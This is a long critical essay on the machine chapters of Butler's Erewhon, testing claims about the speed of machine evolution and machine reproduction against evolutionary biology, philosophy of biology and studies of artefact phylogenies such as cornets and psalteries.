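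Calculation, by contrast, became much faster. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), the economist William Nordhaus compared the performance of calculating devices since the mid-nineteenth century. He found that it had improved on calculation by hand by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion, depending on the standard used, and that the trend changed sharply around the Second World War. In 2024 the American supercomputer El Capitan carried out about 1.7 billion billion arithmetical operations a second, roughly thirty billion billion times the arithmometer's speed. Butler's philosopher, writing in 1872, used the steam engine as his main example and mentioned the sum-engine only in passing, but the sum-engine turned out to suit his argument far better.

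### Comparing machines with animals

To say that machines change *faster than animals*, one needs a unit that applies to both. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane proposed one in 1949 and named it the darwin. If a trait changes from x₁ to x₂ over a time t, measured in millions of years, its rate is

(ln x₂ − ln x₁) / t.

One darwin is a change by a factor of about 2.718 in a million years. Because the unit is logarithmic, it measures proportional change, so mice and elephants that each become 10% longer in the same time have the same rate. A second unit, the haldane, measures change per generation relative to how much individuals vary. It is hard to apply to engines because nobody has settled what counts as a generation of engines.

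The palaeontologist Philip Gingerich collected 521 rates for a paper in 1983, *Rates of Evolution*, and found that they depended heavily on the length of time between the measurements:

| Kind of evidence | Typical interval | Typical rate in darwins |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory selection experiments | 3.7 years | 58,700 |
| Animals colonising new places | 170 years | 370 |
| Mammals since the last ice age | 8,200 years | 3.7 |
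| Older fossils | 3.8 million years | 0.08 |

Measured rates of evolution are higher over short periods partly because change reverses. If a drought makes a bird population's beaks 10% longer in ten years and wet weather undoes this in the next ten, the rate is about 9,500 darwins over the first decade and zero over the full twenty years. Animals also vary within a fairly narrow range, so dividing similar amounts of change by very different lengths of time gives very different rates. Brian O'Meara and Jeremy Beaulieu argued in 2024 that measurement error produces much of the pattern. A 2% error looks like a rate of about 2,000 darwins over ten years, but only 0.02 over a million.

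The philosopher makes this mistake. He sets a thousand years of machines beside twenty million years of animals, and the shorter record would look faster even if the two were changing in the same way. Computing shows the size of the mistake. Nordhaus's lower figure, spread over about 150 years, comes to nearly 190,000 darwins. That is more than two million times the rate for Gingerich's older fossils, but about 500 times the rate for animals colonising new places, measured over an interval of similar length. The Cornish engines' best thirty years come to about 37,000 darwins, which is slower than the typical selection experiment, although those experiments were shorter, which raises their measured rates.

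These comparisons are rough, because a calculator's speed and a bone's length are such different traits that a doubling may not mean the same thing in both. Researchers who want to compare similar traits have therefore measured ordinary features of artefacts.

In *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, Perreault (2012) compared rates of change in human technologies with rates of change in animal bodies. He found that both rates are lower when measured over longer intervals, which partly explains why recent culture seems to change so quickly. Technologies still changed faster when he compared rates over equal intervals, and also when he allowed for differences in how quickly species breed. He concluded that culture lets people change over periods so short that normally only short-lived species can evolve in them.

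Ben Lambert, Armand Leroi and colleagues reached a different result in *The Pace of Modern Culture* (2020). They compared the rates of change in pop songs, novels, medical articles and cars with those in wild animal populations, such as Darwin's finches. The cultural products changed about as fast as many of the animals. Often the products' traits did not drift freely, and something seemed to hold them near a preferred value or push them in one direction, as selection does in animals.

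The two studies need not contradict each other. Perreault studied technologies, while three of Lambert's four collections were songs and writing, which have no obvious reason to keep improving. Lambert's animals may also have changed unusually quickly, since biologists tend to spend years watching populations they expect to change. I don't think either result settles the question for steam engines. Perreault's is more relevant to the philosopher's argument, and it supports his claim about speed, though by much less than his own figures suggest.

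The records also have gaps. *Cultural Evolutionary Tipping Points in the Storage and Transmission of Information* notes that the pace of cultural change is rarely constant and that few people have measured it directly. *Game-Changing Innovations* warns that a sparse record can make gradual change look abrupt. For example, an Erewhonian who knew only a medieval cart and a locomotive would think the change from one to the other had been sudden.

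Units of this kind cannot measure the changes that alarm the philosopher most. He worries more about machines acquiring stomachs, ears and speech than about an engine becoming 10% more efficient. When a trait is new, its starting value x₁ is zero, and zero has no logarithm, so the rate cannot be calculated.

### Fast towards what?

Suppose that machines really are changing much faster than any animal. The philosopher's reasoning then seems to run like this:

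1. Animals changed slowly and became conscious.
2. Machines are changing much faster.
3. So machines will become conscious too, and sooner.

However fast machines change, the conclusion follows only if they are changing in the ways that made animals conscious. Between the 1810s and the 1840s, for example, Cornish engineers raised the steam pressure, let the steam expand further and insulated the cylinders. These changes saved coal, but it is hard to see why they would bring an engine closer to feeling anything.

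Clocks are an even clearer case of rapid improvement without consciousness. On a voyage to Jamaica in 1761 and 1762, John Harrison's marine timekeeper lost about five seconds in 81 days, whereas a good watch a century earlier might have lost several minutes in a single day. Despite this enormous gain in precision, the timekeeper was no more aware of the hour than a sundial is. Influenza viruses also evolve far faster than any animal, and nobody thinks that this puts them on the way to having minds.

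Two of Butler's contemporaries saw more clearly than his philosopher does what kind of change might lead a machine towards thought. *Babbage Meets Darwin* describes a talk that one of them, the economist Alfred Marshall, gave to a Cambridge discussion club in about 1867. Marshall imagined a machine full of wheels. Whenever two wheels turned together, the machine linked them with a slightly loose band, and each repetition tightened the band, until turning one wheel would turn the other. A machine like that could learn which things go together, though this doesn't settle whether it would be conscious. The change Marshall described had nothing to do with burning coal more efficiently.

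George Eliot took seriously the possibility that machines could advance without becoming conscious. In *Impressions of Theophrastus Such* (1879), her narrator imagines machines that progress as quickly as Butler's philosopher predicts and outlast the human race. They fill the planet and do everything as delicately as people do, with "no consciousness there even to enjoy the silence".

Eliot's story also shows which part of the philosopher's argument still holds. If machines might supersede people without being conscious, their rapid progress is a reason to watch them whatever it leads to. A country has less time to correct its mistakes when things change quickly, so the philosopher is sensible to want machines checked "while we can still check" them. But this is a worry about power, and he cannot count it as evidence that the machines will become conscious.

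### Still in their infancy

When someone points to something machines cannot do, the philosopher's standard reply is that machines are too young. He concedes that the human body is more versatile than the vapour-engine, but says that "man's body is an older thing" and asks what the engine might become with half the time man has had. He also concedes that machines have only the germ of a reproductive system, but says that they have only just acquired a mouth and stomach. They cope badly with emergencies, which he explains in the last chapter in Standard Ebooks' text by saying that they are "mere skeletons without muscles and flesh".

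This argument has some merit, because if a trait takes millions of years to appear, its absence after a thousand is almost no evidence that it never will. For example, suppose that consciousness had a steady chance of arising in machines and took a million years on average. The chance of seeing none in the first thousand years would be 99.9%. If machines would never become conscious, that chance would be 100%, so the observation hardly favours one view over the other.

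But for the same reason, the reply does not support the philosopher. It excuses the lack of evidence without supplying any, and it could excuse the lack of anything else. Machines cannot fall in love, enjoy music or regret their mistakes, and in each case he could say that they are still in their infancy, even a hundred thousand years from now. He could also say it of spades, which are far older than steam engines and have shown no sign of developing any of these abilities.

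Much of the argument's persuasiveness comes from the word "infancy". We know that a baby who cannot talk will probably learn to, because we have seen many babies do it, but nobody has seen a class of machines grow up. Calling the vapour-engine an infant assumes that it belongs to a kind of thing that matures, which is what the philosopher has to prove.

His two claims are also in tension, because the faster machines develop, the harder it is to explain why they are still so far behind. Animals took roughly three billion years to get from the first life to consciousness. If machines needed the same amount of development, they would have to develop at least 30,000 times as fast to become conscious within his hundred thousand years. If they were developing three million times as fast, they should be conscious already. The range between those figures is wide, so both claims can be true, but he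 gives no reason to think that the true speed falls within it or that machines need as much development as animals did.

He could have made the reply respectable by naming a trait, a date, and what evidence would count against him. Thomson was similarly specific about the age of the earth. His limits of 20 million and 400 million years were badly wrong, but he stated them along with his assumptions, so later scientists could find out that they were wrong and why.

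## The case that machines reproduce through people

In the first machine chapter, which the New Zealand Electronic Text Collection has online, the philosopher argues that conscious machines might descend from unconscious ones. He allows only one objection, that machines seem to have no reproductive system, but he calls this absence "only apparent" and promises to show why later.

As Atmore reconstructs it, the objection is that machines can't be conscious because a conscious thing must be animate, an animate thing must have a reproductive system, and machines have none. This argument is weak whether or not machines can reproduce, because mules are almost always sterile and nobody doubts that they feel. But reproduction still matters to the philosopher, because he expects improvements in machines to "descend with modification from generation to generation", which is Darwin's language, and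 that requires machines to have offspring.

### A system for reproduction

In Standard Ebooks' *The Machines—Continued*, the philosopher addresses four objections in turn. The first is that machines have no reproductive system and seem unlikely ever to get one. He grants that they cannot marry, and that nobody will see the offspring of two vapour-engines playing about the door of the shed, "however greatly we might desire to do so". But plants reproduce very differently from animals, and both count as reproduction, which is a fair counterexample to the view that reproduction has to look like the animal kind.

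He then asks, "What is a reproductive system, if it be not a system for reproduction?" He says that any machine that can systematically reproduce another machine has a reproductive system, and that other machines have helped produce nearly all machines.

Here the philosopher is stretching the definition of reproduction. A printer reproduces an engraving by making more copies of it, while a rabbit reproduces by having young. The objector meant the rabbit's kind of reproduction, but the philosopher answers with the printer's. His question sounds too obvious to dispute because the same word appears in both halves. Machines certainly have a reproductive system in the printer's sense, just as loaves have one in a bakery, but no objector had denied that.

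People were worrying about machine reproduction before the "Book of the Machines" appeared in 1872. *Babbage Meets Darwin* quotes Benjamin Disraeli's novel *Coningsby* (1844), whose narrator finds the sight of machines making machines "the mystery of mysteries". It also quotes Butler's newspaper article of 1863, which claimed that machinery was already becoming the parent of machines "often after its own kind". Butler's philosopher is more careful in 1872. He admits that machines do not produce their own kind, so he has to explain how they can still be said to reproduce.

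### The bee and the clover

The objector now says that people make the machines do it. The philosopher replies that insects do the same for many plants, and asks whether anyone denies that red clover has a reproductive system because the humble bee "must aid and abet it". (Humble bee is an old name for the bumblebee.)

Butler is right that red clover needs insects to reproduce. Each head is a cluster of narrow flowers with nectar at the bottom of each tube. A red clover plant cannot fertilise itself, so an insect heavy enough to push down the petals that enclose the pollen has to bring pollen from another plant. Darwin tested this by keeping bees off some of the heads. According to Darwin Online, 100 heads that bees could reach produced 2,700 seeds, and 100 protected heads produced none. With white clover, 20 open heads produced 2,290 seeds and 20 protected heads produced none.

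As he revised *On the Origin of Species*, Darwin became surer that clovers need bees. In 1859 he wrote only that bees were "at least highly beneficial" to clovers. He first included the seed counts in 1861, and by 1872 he wrote that the fertility of red clover "absolutely depends" on bees moving the petals.

His test shows that something about the size of a bee has to visit the flowers, but not which insect. The philosopher says that it must be the humble bee "and the humble bee only", and Darwin too thought that no other bee could reach the nectar. But Darwin Online shows that he also passed on a report, without vouching for it, that hive-bees visit the second crop after mowing, when the flowers are smaller. Isaac Hopkins, the New Zealand government's bee expert, later partly supported this, telling the newspaper *Truth* that his Italian honey bees had worked red clover to any extent in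 about one season in three, and only on the second crop. Papers Past's *Pollination of Red Clover*, a 1955 newspaper report, credits honey bees with a material share of the seed. So "only" is too strong, but any outside pollinator would serve the philosopher's argument.

Settlers in New Zealand accidentally repeated Darwin's experiment. Honey bees had been in the country since 1839, but according to An Encyclopaedia of New Zealand's *Bees, Bumble* (1966), red clover set no seed there. Farmers who sowed it for fodder had to keep importing seed, which cost "a very large sum" every year, a correspondent wrote in National Library of New Zealand's *Introduction of the Humble Bee into New Zealand* (1881). Canterbury, where Butler farmed sheep in the early 1860s, was one of the districts affected.

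After several failures, the Canterbury Acclimatisation Society released 93 bumblebees, the survivors of more than 500, near Christchurch in 1885. Papers Past's *The Humble Bee* reports that fields of red clover were full of seed within twelve months. Papers Past's *Bees and Clover* values the seed produced in the first nine years at £200,000.

This evidence is less tidy than Darwin's, because nobody kept a field without bees for comparison. Thomson (1921), in *Wild Life in New Zealand*, also recalls an exception, a friend who harvested a large quantity of fine seed from a small patch as early as 1858, perhaps because honey bees had come for the pollen. Thomson adds that the Canterbury farmers asked for one species of bee because Darwin had named it, and that the naturalist Fritz Müller later pointed out that its tongue was too short for the clover. But the country people who collected the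 bees in England dug up whatever they could find, and they sent four species.

The clover is therefore a counterexample to the rule that anything needing an outsider to reproduce has no reproductive system. Maize would be an even clearer one, since its kernels stay wrapped in the husk and it would soon die out if farmers stopped sowing it. But a brick also needs an outsider before there can be another brick, and it has no reproductive system. The clover example therefore doesn't show whether engines have one.

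The philosopher goes further and calls the bee "a part of the reproductive system of the clover". He doesn't need this claim for his counterexample, but he needs it to argue next that people are part of the reproductive system of machines. New Zealand's clover before 1885 fits this claim poorly. It had working flowers, pollen and ovules and lacked only a pollinator, so it is more natural to say that its reproductive system was complete but idle. And if the bee is a part because no seed forms without it, then so are rain and the ship that brought the farmers their seed.

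The philosopher also mentions sperm, the "minute animalcules" from which each person springs, which act "with no thought or heed" of what we might think about it. They are a poor example of outside help, since a man's own body makes them and each carries half of his hereditary material. They do support the smaller point that something can take part in reproduction without intending to. A bee pollinates flowers while looking for nectar, and a manufacturer builds machines to make a profit, so the fact that nobody builds lathes for the sake of lathes is no objection to the philosopher's argument.

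### The thimble, the butterfly and the ants

The third objection, the best of the four, is that the machines that make machinery do not make more of their own kind. A machine can make a thimble, but the thimble was not made by another thimble and will never make one.

The philosopher answers that very few creatures reproduce after their own kind either. A butterfly lays an egg, which has several stages to go through:

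butterfly → egg → caterpillar → chrysalis → butterfly

He offers this as a counterexample, and it would refute anyone who held that a parent must directly produce something that looks like itself. The objector held something else. His complaint was that a thimble leads to no further thimble however long one waits. Its line is

thimble press → thimble

and there it stops, whereas the butterfly's comes back to a butterfly. The philosopher has changed the meaning of "kind" from a species to a stage of life. An egg laid by a cabbage white is already a cabbage white.

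Thimbles do lead to more thimbles in a roundabout way, since they protect the fingers of tailors, whose coats warm the men who build thimble presses. But thimbles get their shape from the die in the press, not from earlier thimbles, so they cannot pass on any improvement of their own. A butterfly with an unusual hereditary spot on its wing will probably have some descendants with the same spot, but if somebody dents a thimble, no later thimble will have the dent, however many coats the tailor makes. To change the next thousand thimbles, one has to alter the die.

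The philosopher gives a better answer when he guesses that in the future "certain classes of machines may be alone fertile", while the rest do other work, just as most ants and bees never breed. These insects are a good counterexample to the rule that every member of a kind must reproduce if the kind does. Most of the bumblebees in a clover field are workers, which pollinate the clover but seldom breed. On this view the thimble is like a worker bee, so we shouldn't expect it to reproduce.

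The repair works only if there is also a queen. An ant queen lays eggs that become workers and others that become new queens, which can lay eggs after she dies. The thimble press makes thimbles but no presses, so it resembles a queen that lays only workers, whose colony would end with her. For the comparison to hold, some machine must make another of its own kind, either directly or through a chain of other machines. A lathe comes closer than a press because it can turn some of the parts for another lathe. If the tools in a workshop could make one another, the workshop would be the colony, and the vapour-engine that drove them could count as one of its workers. The ants show that this arrangement is possible among living things, but not that any workshop has it.

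Darwin had a similar puzzle about real ants, since sterile workers cannot pass on the traits that make them useful. He proposed that selection acts on the family. A queen whose workers do well leaves more queens, which inherit her capacity to produce such workers. Similarly, when a thimble sells well, the manufacturer orders more presses. But the new presses make good thimbles because he orders the same die, whereas the queen's own eggs carry whatever made her workers good.

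### An engine's many parents

The last objection is that no vapour-engine was ever made entirely by one or two others. The philosopher replies that people are misled by treating a complicated machine as one thing. "In truth it is a city or society," he says, "each member of which was bred truly after its kind." Each part of the engine has its own special breeders, and another department assembles the parts. People expect a single centre of reproduction only because their own bodies have one.

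This comparison shifts the question from what gives birth to engines to what gives birth to rods and valves. He is correct that reproduction needs no single centre, and the botany of his day could have given him an example. In the late 1860s the Swiss botanist Simon Schwendener argued that a lichen is a fungus and an alga living together. In many lichens the fungus spreads by its own spores, and a new lichen forms only where a spore meets a suitable alga. Atmore sympathises with the philosopher here. He thinks machines divide the work of reproduction far more finely than any animal does, but that this doesn't disqualify them from reproducing.

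The fungus in a lichen came from another fungus, whereas the bolts in an engine did not come from other bolts. The philosopher has just conceded that machines do not make their own kind, and he contradicts this when he says that each part was bred "truly after its kind". If a thimble has no offspring, neither does any part of an engine, so dividing the engine into parts does not show that it reproduces.

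The word "breeder" can mean either an animal that reproduces or a person who breeds animals, which makes the difference between the two easy to miss. A machine that stamps out bolts is at most a breeder in the second sense, and a person who breeds pigeons has to start with pigeons.

Taylor and Dorin (2018), in *Past Visions of Artificial Futures*, read the passage more generously, as an early account of collective reproduction, in which a mixed group of machines makes more machines and no single one copies itself. This is probably the strongest version of the philosopher's idea, because the group may be able to reproduce even if no member can do so alone. They find the idea again in Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), where robots do most of the work in the factory that makes robots. But the humans keep the formula for the robots' living material in a safe, and without it the robots will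 die out when the present ones wear out.

### Who does what

Čapek's plot separates two jobs that the philosopher treats as one, making a thing and supplying its design. The table adds supplying the material and selection, which is whatever causes some versions to leave more copies than others.

| | Design | Material | Assembly | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red clover | Genes of two parent plants | The mother plant, from soil, air and water | The mother plant builds the seed after a bee brings pollen | Weather, grazing animals, bees, and farmers who choose seed |
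| Virus | Genes of an earlier virus | The infected cell | The cell makes the parts, which in many viruses fit together unaided | The host's defences, and the chance of reaching new hosts |
| Steam engine | Engineers, who may copy an earlier engine | Miners and ironworkers | Fitters and their machine tools | Buyers and owners |

An objector who accepts the clover example might still argue that a thing has no reproductive system if outsiders do *nearly all* the work, since the bee only carries pollen. Viruses are a counterexample. A virus cannot multiply outside a cell, and inside one it uses the cell's raw materials and most of its equipment. Biologists still say that viruses reproduce, so an engine's need for miners and fitters does not rule out machine reproduction. Selection by people does not rule it out either, since people also choose which racehorses to breed from.

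That leaves the question of design. In 1957 Heinz Fraenkel-Conrat and Bea Singer took apart two strains of tobacco mosaic virus, which consists of a strand of RNA in a protein coat. They put the RNA of one strain into the protein of the other and infected tobacco plants with the mixture. The new viruses had the coat of the strain that supplied the RNA, not the strain that supplied the protein. The tobacco cells built the new viruses, but what they built depended on the viral RNA.

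An engine has less influence over the next engine than an animal has over its offspring. The American botanist Asa Gray saw the difficulty in 1860, in a review of Darwin that *Babbage Meets Darwin* quotes. He compared species to boats, which people alter a little at a time, keeping the best sorts for each use while the others go out of existence. But he had to begin one sentence with "If boats could engender", because boats would need offspring to pass on their variations as cattle do. In practice, improvements pass from one boat to the next because the boatbuilder remembers what worked.

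Some artefacts come closer to reproducing than boats do. When a locksmith copies a key, a guide follows the notches of the old key while a cutter makes the same notches in a blank, so the old key determines the shape of the new one. Any slight error in the copy will also appear in copies made from it. The locksmith supplies the material and the work, much as a cell does for a virus.

### Two modern definitions

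Philosophers of biology disagree about whether a case like the key should count as reproduction. James Griesemer, in papers published around 2000, argued that reproduction requires material overlap, meaning that some parts of the offspring were once parts of the parent. When a bacterium divides, each daughter cell contains some of the parent's material. A clover seed was once part of the mother plant. A photocopy contains nothing of the original page, so by this standard the page has not reproduced. Griesemer also required that the offspring be able to develop until it can reproduce. The overlap matters because the parent passes on working parts that start the offspring's development.

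By this standard engines do not reproduce, since a new engine normally contains no part of an old one. The treatise does describe a kind of overlap when the machines' human servants work up "their deceased members into new forms of mechanical existence". But melting a boiler destroys the organisation that made it a boiler, so the new engine receives only iron. If a fitter instead moves a sound boiler into a new engine, there is overlap but no multiplication, because the new engine replaces the old one.

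Peter Godfrey-Smith thinks the requirement is too strict, and in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009) he gives retroviruses such as HIV as a counterexample. Inside an infected cell, an enzyme that came in with the virus copies the virus's RNA into DNA. The copy enters the cell's chromosomes, and the cell makes new RNA from it. The new viruses need not contain any of the old one's genetic material, yet they are plainly its offspring. Griesemer later responded by treating the virus and the cell as a hybrid that develops as one thing. Applied to engines, his response would suggest that the whole engineering works, including its people, reproduces, if anything does, rather than the vapour-engine.

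Godfrey-Smith describes three kinds of reproducer. A bacterium is a *simple* reproducer, because it multiplies with its own machinery and has no smaller parts that do so. An animal is a *collective* reproducer, because it is made of cells that also reproduce. Viruses and chromosomes are *scaffolded* reproducers, because machinery outside them copies them.

The philosopher's city would have to be a collective reproducer, but it fails to qualify because its members have no offspring. Scaffolded reproduction suits his argument much better. It allows extensive outside help and does not require parent and offspring to overlap, but there must be a parent, an earlier thing of the same sort that is causally responsible for the later one. The key meets this condition, and so, more doubtfully, does an engine that a mechanic has built by measuring a rival's engine bolt by bolt. But if a firm builds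 twenty engines from one set of drawings, none is the parent of another, and it would be more natural to say that the engines are offspring of the drawings. Godfrey-Smith accepts marginal cases, but most steam engines are at best marginal cases of reproduction.

### A defence from 1972

Gilles Deleuze, a philosopher, and Félix Guattari, a psychoanalyst, defended these pages in *Anti-Oedipus* (1972), a century after *Erewhon*. Mechanists say that living things are machines, while vitalists say that living things have something machines lack. Deleuze and Guattari thought both sides assumed that an organism is a single thing and that a machine is too. They quote Butler's passages on the clover and the city at length, and praise him for rejecting both assumptions. On their reading, an organism is a collection of parts that work with parts of other organisms, and so is an engine. They therefore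 see no objection in the fact that machines reproduce only through people, because living things also reproduce through one another.

Deleuze and Guattari add the example of orchids that imitate the look and scent of a female wasp. The male wasp picks up pollen while trying to mate with the flower. They say that the orchid has captured a piece of the wasp's code, and they see the same thing in the clover and the bee. Butler's philosopher similarly accuses machines of preying on man's preference for "his material over his spiritual interests". The likeness is imperfect, since engineers design engines to attract buyers, while nobody designed the orchid to attract wasps.

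Their defence does remove the need for a single parent, but it creates a problem they do not consider. If an engine is only a collection of parts that belong equally to the mine, the foundry and the railway, it is unclear whose reproductive system the philosopher is talking about. He wants readers to fear a race of machines with descendants, but a race needs distinguishable members.

Deleuze and Guattari also credit Butler with the view that machines are limbs. In the novel, the second writer argues this to prove the philosopher wrong.

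### Machines as limbs

The second writer replies that there is nothing there to reproduce, because machines are "extra-corporeal limbs" and man is a "machinate mammal". A spade lengthens the arm, and a pocket-book holds memories. Atmore quotes the writer's description of a train as a "seven-leagued foot" that five hundred people can own at once. A human arm has no reproductive system, and new arms appear because people reproduce. If engines are limbs, an increase in their number means only that people are growing more limbs.

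Butler had published this view before he wrote the novel. *Babbage Meets Darwin* describes an 1865 article in which he called people "children of the plough, the spade, and the ship" and said that natural selection had preserved the new limbs. In a later preface, Butler recalls that a second newspaper article had treated machines "from a different point of view", that he used it in *Erewhon*, and that it eventually led him to *Life and Habit*. He therefore argued both sides, and later developed the view of machines as limbs in earnest.

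The reply uses the philosopher's own method. He stretched "machine" to include an egg-shell, and the second writer stretches "limb" to include a railway train. But people are born with arms and have to pay to use a train. An engine can also pass to its owner's heirs or creditors when he dies, whereas his arm dies with him. The philosopher could therefore still be right to worry, because a thing that outlasts one owner and passes to another could have a history of its own.

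The two writers also agree about more than they admit. Critical Posthumanism, an online reference work, notes in an entry on the novel that both describe people and machines as shaping each other. The philosopher says that machines "act upon man and make him man" as much as man makes machines. The writers disagree about whether people and machines that shape each other in this way should be called one thing or two.

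One way to decide is to ask whose interests the spread of machines serves. People would have no reason to grow limbs that served them badly, but a virus can spread while it ruins its host. The philosopher points out that many people spend their lives tending machines and that anyone who neglects them falls behind. This looks like the spread of a virus, but the second writer explains it more simply as competition between people. If one mill-owner buys better looms, his rivals must buy them too, and all of them may end up worse off, even if the looms have no interests of their own.

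### Only the germ

Midway through these replies, the philosopher concedes that the parallel with living things is incomplete and that machines so far have only "the germ of a true reproductive system".

The admission is honest, but it doesn't fit his definition. If a reproductive system is any system for reproduction, the machines of 1872 already had a complete one in their foundries, lathes and fitters, not just the germ of one. By speaking of *true* reproduction, he accepts that the objector had a stricter standard in mind and that machines do not yet meet it.

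He then resorts to prediction, as he does with other things that machines cannot yet do, and suggests that they may advance as much towards true reproduction as they recently did towards feeding. He expects the present system, which he calls exceedingly complex, to become simpler and "more intelligibly organised" in twenty thousand or a hundred thousand years, because people believe they benefit from making machines breed better. But people also profit from dividing the work among more trades and more specialised tools, which makes the system more complicated. For the germ to grow into what he calls true reproduction, machines would have to take over the work people now do to make them, including the design.

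## What real machines show about descent and self-reproduction

In a long digression, the philosopher compared the parts of machines to show that they were related, as botanists can do with plants without watching them set seed. The narrator lost the digression, but his summary in the Standard Ebooks text gives the main steps. The philosopher sorted machines into genera, species and smaller groups. He took likenesses between machines that did quite different jobs as signs of a common ancestor. He found some machines that connected apparently unrelated types, and argued that many more such links had existed and perished. He also noticed that machines tended to revert to older forms, and that many had feeble, useless parts that had once served an ancestor.

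Darwin used all these kinds of evidence for living things, but they are not equally strong. Sorting things into groups within groups proves little by itself, because people can sort almost anything that way. The second writer sorts human beings by horse-power into genera, species and varieties, according to how many machines they can command, with millionaires at the top. Such a classification is not evidence that the members of a group share an ancestor. The perished links don't help either, because a link that left no trace can't be distinguished from one that never existed.

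### The knob on the tobacco-pipe

Useless parts are better evidence. The Erewhonian who had given the narrator the treatise examined the narrator's tobacco-pipe, found a little knob under the bowl, and said it must be rudimentary, the same organ as the rim at the bottom of a cup. He guessed that early pipes had a broad, flat foot there so that a smoker could rest the hot bowl on a table without marking it. He expected the knob to become an ornamental leaf or even a butterfly on some pipes and to disappear from others. Back in England, the narrator looked this up and found that his friend was right.

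Real pipes roughly fit this description. Many seventeenth-century English clay pipes have a flat heel that the bowl can stand on, and many later ones have only a narrow spur.

The friend's reasoning is good. If two pipes have a working foot, their makers may have thought of it separately, because both wanted to protect a table. But nobody designing a pipe from scratch would add a foot too small to stand on, so a maker who added one was probably copying an older pipe. Some early English railway carriages are evidence of similar copying, since their builders shaped the sides like a row of stagecoach bodies.

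He is wrong to say that "use and disuse" reduced the pipe's knob. Many naturalists, including Darwin, believed that if animals stopped using an organ, it would shrink in their descendants. But a pipe cannot pass on such a change. The knob is evidence that pipe designs developed from earlier ones, not that any pipe had a parent.

### People do the struggling

Darwin also needed a cause of change, and he found it in the struggle for existence. The philosopher admits in the second machine chapter that machines cannot struggle, but says that they "have got man to do their struggling for them". People encourage good machines and destroy bad ones, much as the struggle among animals kills the weaker and lets the stronger breed. Anyone who neglects this duty falls behind his competitors and may even die. In the last chapter the philosopher adds that people are selecting improvements that help machines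 cope with emergencies.

This is more like pigeon breeding than the struggle between wild animals. But a pigeon fancier only chooses which birds will breed. The birds produce the young, which vary without his help and inherit their parents' features. With machines, people do all of this. Inventors think of the variations, and draughtsmen and foremen pass them on. The phrase "have got man to" also suggests that the machines arranged matters. The philosopher has no evidence that they did, and a mill-owner buys a better loom because he wants cheaper cloth.

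Selection by buyers also favours only what buyers will pay for. A faster loom would soon spread through the trade, but a dim feeling of the thread would not help a loom spread unless it improved the cloth. So even if competition makes machines improve without end, it does not particularly favour consciousness.

The philosopher considers a related objection, that however well machines may one day hear and speak, they will do it for our advantage and not their own. The objector adds that a machine goes extinct when it stops serving people, and that the vapour-engine is only a more economical kind of horse, so machines must always be man's inferiors.

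He replies that "the servant glides by imperceptible approaches into the master", and his evidence is how heavily people already depend on machines. He says machines "serve that they may rule" and do not mind when people destroy a whole race of them, provided that people make a better one in its place.

The objector's "always" is too strong. The sultans of Egypt bought slave soldiers, the Mamluks, because they were useful, and in 1250 the Mamluks took over the country. But the philosopher's reply also has a gap. People depend on wheat too. They sow it on more than 200 million hectares and protect it from weeds, and many would starve without it, yet wheat does not govern them. The Mamluks could become masters because they had aims of their own. To show that engines might do the same, the philosopher would have to show that engines have aims or will acquire them, and people's dependence on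 engines is not evidence of that.

### If boats could engender

Asa Gray compared boats to species in *Darwin on the Origin of Species* (1860), twelve years before *Erewhon*. *Babbage Meets Darwin* suggests that this may be the first published comparison between biological and technological evolution. Gray thought that if boats could reproduce, the first boat would develop into the scow, the skiff and the sloop, and boats of intermediate design would become extinct.

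Gray then used the same boats to allow for the older view that God created species separately. When steam arrived, he said, an owner could add an engine to an old vessel, but it was wiser to build a new one on a modified plan. He thought this might correspond to the special creation of a species, and that both methods might occur in nature.

The comparison therefore gives little support to descent alone, since Gray could fit either theory to it. But he exaggerated the break. Early ocean steamers still had masts and sails, so even designers who started afresh kept much of what shipbuilders already knew. A jump in design is rarely complete, and the philosopher could count those masts as connecting links.

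Gray's "if" marks the real difficulty, and the economist Alfred Marshall saw how to remove it. In his talk of about 1867, quoted in *Babbage Meets Darwin*, he supposed that a machine that could learn might also make others like itself. The copies would vary slightly by accident, and those best suited to their surroundings would get fuel most easily and keep running longest. Nobody would have to choose the better machines or pass on their improvements, so this would be natural selection in Darwin's sense. But Marshall's machine was hypothetical, unlike Gray's boats and the philosopher's engines.

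### Cornets and psalteries

Researchers have since used biologists' methods to draw family trees for real artefacts. A biologist might record each species' features and then look for the tree that explains them with the fewest changes. This works well if features pass only from parent to offspring.

The American palaeontologist Niles Eldredge used biologists' methods to build evolutionary trees of cornets, brass instruments similar to small trumpets, which he had collected for decades. His first tree covered 36 cornets and used 17 features. *Cornets* (2013), a post on a blog about evolutionary networks, explains that the tree looked more like a bush because new features appeared in many branches in quick bursts. Eldredge thought this happened because makers could immediately transfer an innovation from one line of instruments to another. He concluded that most of the methods biologists use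 to reconstruct history were unsuitable for artefacts.

In 2007 he and the biologist Ilya Tëmkin published a new diagram of 39 cornets in *Phylogenetics and Material Cultural Evolution*. They analysed the same data in three ways:

- They built a tree by joining the most similar instruments step by step.
- They searched for the trees that needed the fewest changes.
- They computed a network that allowed cross-links between branches.

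They then drew the cross-links onto the tree of similar instruments and kept only those that at least one feature in the fewest-change trees supported. *Cornets* expresses doubt that anyone else could repeat this procedure, so the individual links deserve some caution.

A plain tree cannot represent the known history of the cornet. In about 1855 the Paris maker Antoine Courtois moved the bell, the flared end of the tube, from the right of the valves to the left, which gave the player a better grip. The design caught on in Britain almost at once, and makers soon moved the bell on their cheaper cornets too, which still had an older type of valve. An old line thus acquired a feature invented on a newer one, whereas lines in a plain tree never rejoin after they split.

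Makers can also revive an extinct design from drawings, which breeders cannot do with an extinct animal. Around 1900 nearly all makers gave up the dominant Victorian cornet, which had a deep bend in its bell like a shepherd's crook. Modern makers have revived it, and they can work from old instruments, catalogues and patent drawings.

Different parts of one artefact can have different histories. In *A Conceptual Network-Based Approach to Inferring the Cultural Evolutionary History*, Veloz, Tëmkin and Gabora (2012) compared 15 Baltic psalteries, which are plucked string instruments similar to zithers. Thirteen dated from the seventeenth to twentieth centuries, and the other two were archaeological finds from medieval Novgorod. They recorded 80 physical features and 20 symbolic ones, such as those with a sacred or ritual meaning.

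When Veloz and colleagues compared only the physical features, the instruments mostly fell into groups that matched their makers' language families, although those of the Latvians and Lithuanians were more scattered. When they compared only the symbolism, the groups followed geography more closely, and the Latvian and Lithuanian instruments were connected with Slavic ones instead of Estonian ones. They suggest that masters taught construction to apprentices who spoke their language, while decorative designs spread between neighbours without affecting how anyone built the instrument.

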